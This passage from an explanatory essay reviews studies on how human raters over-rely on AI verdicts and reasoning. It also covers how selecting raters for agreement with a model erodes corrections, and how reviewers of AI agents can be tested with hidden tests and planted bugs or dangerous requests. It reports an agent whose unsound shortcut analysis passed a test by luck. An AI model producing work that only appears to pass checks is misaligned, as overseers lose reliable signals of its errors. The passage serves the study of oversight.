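Raters face a similar temptation if they see an AI's assessment before giving their own. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of AI assistance lead people to rely too much on the AI. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. To help them, the researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of them.

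Each group of about 70 people saw a different part of the fact-checker's output. The table shows three of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Agreement with AI | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 62% | 73% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | about 74% | 70% |

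The agreement rates and the 45% follow from the accuracy figures. They are approximate because the researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

Search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict made people much less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong. An employer who ranked the three groups by agreement would put the third first, although its catch rate was the lowest. (The difference in overall accuracy between the second and third groups could be due to chance.)

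Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also led to over-reliance. With the verdict alone, people were less accurate when the AI was wrong than they were without help, but the difference was not statistically significant. Search results without selected quotations and a "debate" that presented a case for each answer neither misled people nor made them more accurate.

Everyone who received help had read a warning that the AI could be wrong. Some groups could also earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but in this task the bonus didn't stop them from deferring to the AI's misleading reasoning and verdict.

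Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer made a clear difference. In a later round, unaided accuracy on the same sentences was 74%, up from 67%. Showing raters everything, including the confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70%. An employer may therefore need to retest raters as they gain experience, even if the AI hasn't changed.

### Showing the model's top two answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of questions, including science problems, reading comprehension and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. They showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with a short explanation of each. The test covered 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. The model's top answer was right on 46 and wrong on 76.

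On the 46 questions, accuracy rose from 43.5% without help to 60.9% with it. On the other 76, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. The evidence for that is weaker than in the DeepMind study, because seeing the suggestions didn't make people less accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Some of the 61% would probably have made the same mistake unaided, as doctors often did in the medical studies. Still, the help did little for people on the questions where the model most needed correcting. The participants weren't specialists, and experts might have rejected more of the wrong suggestions.

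### Keeping the raters who agree

Suppose a developer wants to remove careless raters, so it keeps only those who agree with its model's verdicts at least 95% of the time. The model judges 10,000 answers and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Half the raters are careful. They catch 80% of the model's errors and override 5% of its right verdicts, so they agree with it 87.5% of the time. The other half mostly defer to the model. They catch 10% of its errors and override 1% of its right verdicts, so they agree with it 98.1% of the time.

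If each answer goes to one rater, the full group corrects about 450 of the 1,000 errors. After the developer removes the careful raters, the rest correct about 100. The ratings' overall accuracy falls only from 91.8% to 90.1%, which the developer might not notice. But the training data has lost more than three-quarters of its corrections. Giving extra weight to raters who agree with the AI would have a similar but smaller effect.

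The developer could instead keep all the raters and discard individual ratings that contradict the model. If all the raters were careful, this would raise the share of correct ratings from 93.5% to about 98%. But every remaining rating would agree with the model, so none could correct its mistakes.

The loss from discarding disagreements depends on who is usually right when a person and the AI disagree. Across Xu and colleagues' wider set of questions, people were right and the model wrong about 9% of the time. Since the model was 19 points more accurate overall, it must have been right and people wrong about 28% of the time. Discarding disagreements on those questions would remove about three human mistakes for every useful correction. On the 280 sentences in the DeepMind study, however, unaided raters were right in about 58% of their disagreements with the AI.

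A developer could therefore rely on the model when it is confident and on people when it isn't. Jain and colleagues did this with raters who saw the search results and quotations, and reached 91.3% accuracy on their full set of 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the method works only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. On the questions about deceptive behaviour, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

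The harm from selecting raters by agreement is an inference. Neither research team selected raters this way or trained a model on the resulting labels, and neither reports that any developer does so. To test for the harm directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on labels from the raters who agree with it most and the other on labels from the raters who do best on questions with known answers, and then compare the errors each copy makes.

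### Finding out who was right

Reviewers are easier to check in programming than in claims work because people can run the code. An employer can keep a set of tests that neither the agent nor the reviewer has seen, and run them on each change after the reviewer decides. If she approved a change that fails, she missed an error.

Passing a test doesn't prove the work was sound, though. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all, and by luck the result was close enough to pass. A reviewer who rejected that analysis would have been right, but her decision would have counted as a false override because the analysis passed the test.

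Employers can also insert bugs into an agent's changes and score reviewers on them as they would on other planted cases. Anthropic's experiment shows how to do this safely with permission requests. A developer who received one planted dangerous request per working day would see about 100 in five months, enough to roughly estimate the share they catch. The employer should spread these requests across the whole session, since the testers in the experiment did much better at the start than after 50 requests.

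The DeepMind researchers scored raters against known answers. The answer for each sentence was the majority view of three people with special training in fact-checking. The researchers warn that such answers will become harder to collect as models improve, and that some fields, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them.

Known-answer questions have to be difficult enough to test raters' judgement. Xu and colleagues included simple attention checks, which 420 of the 424 people in their unaided group passed, yet even the majority answers were right on only half of the real questions. Attention checks can identify people who aren't reading, but not who judges well. Harder questions work better, as long as raters don't ask a language model for the answers.

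Some work has no test or answer key, so the employer has to pay an expert to check it later. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a researcher named Hall who had an AI agent update an old paper. With little prompting, the agent gathered new data, ran the analyses and drafted a new version. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the work by hand. The agent had got a lot right, but it had missed some of the data and miscoded some of the rest. Random audits of approved work would be expensive for work like this, since each one might take days of an expert's time.
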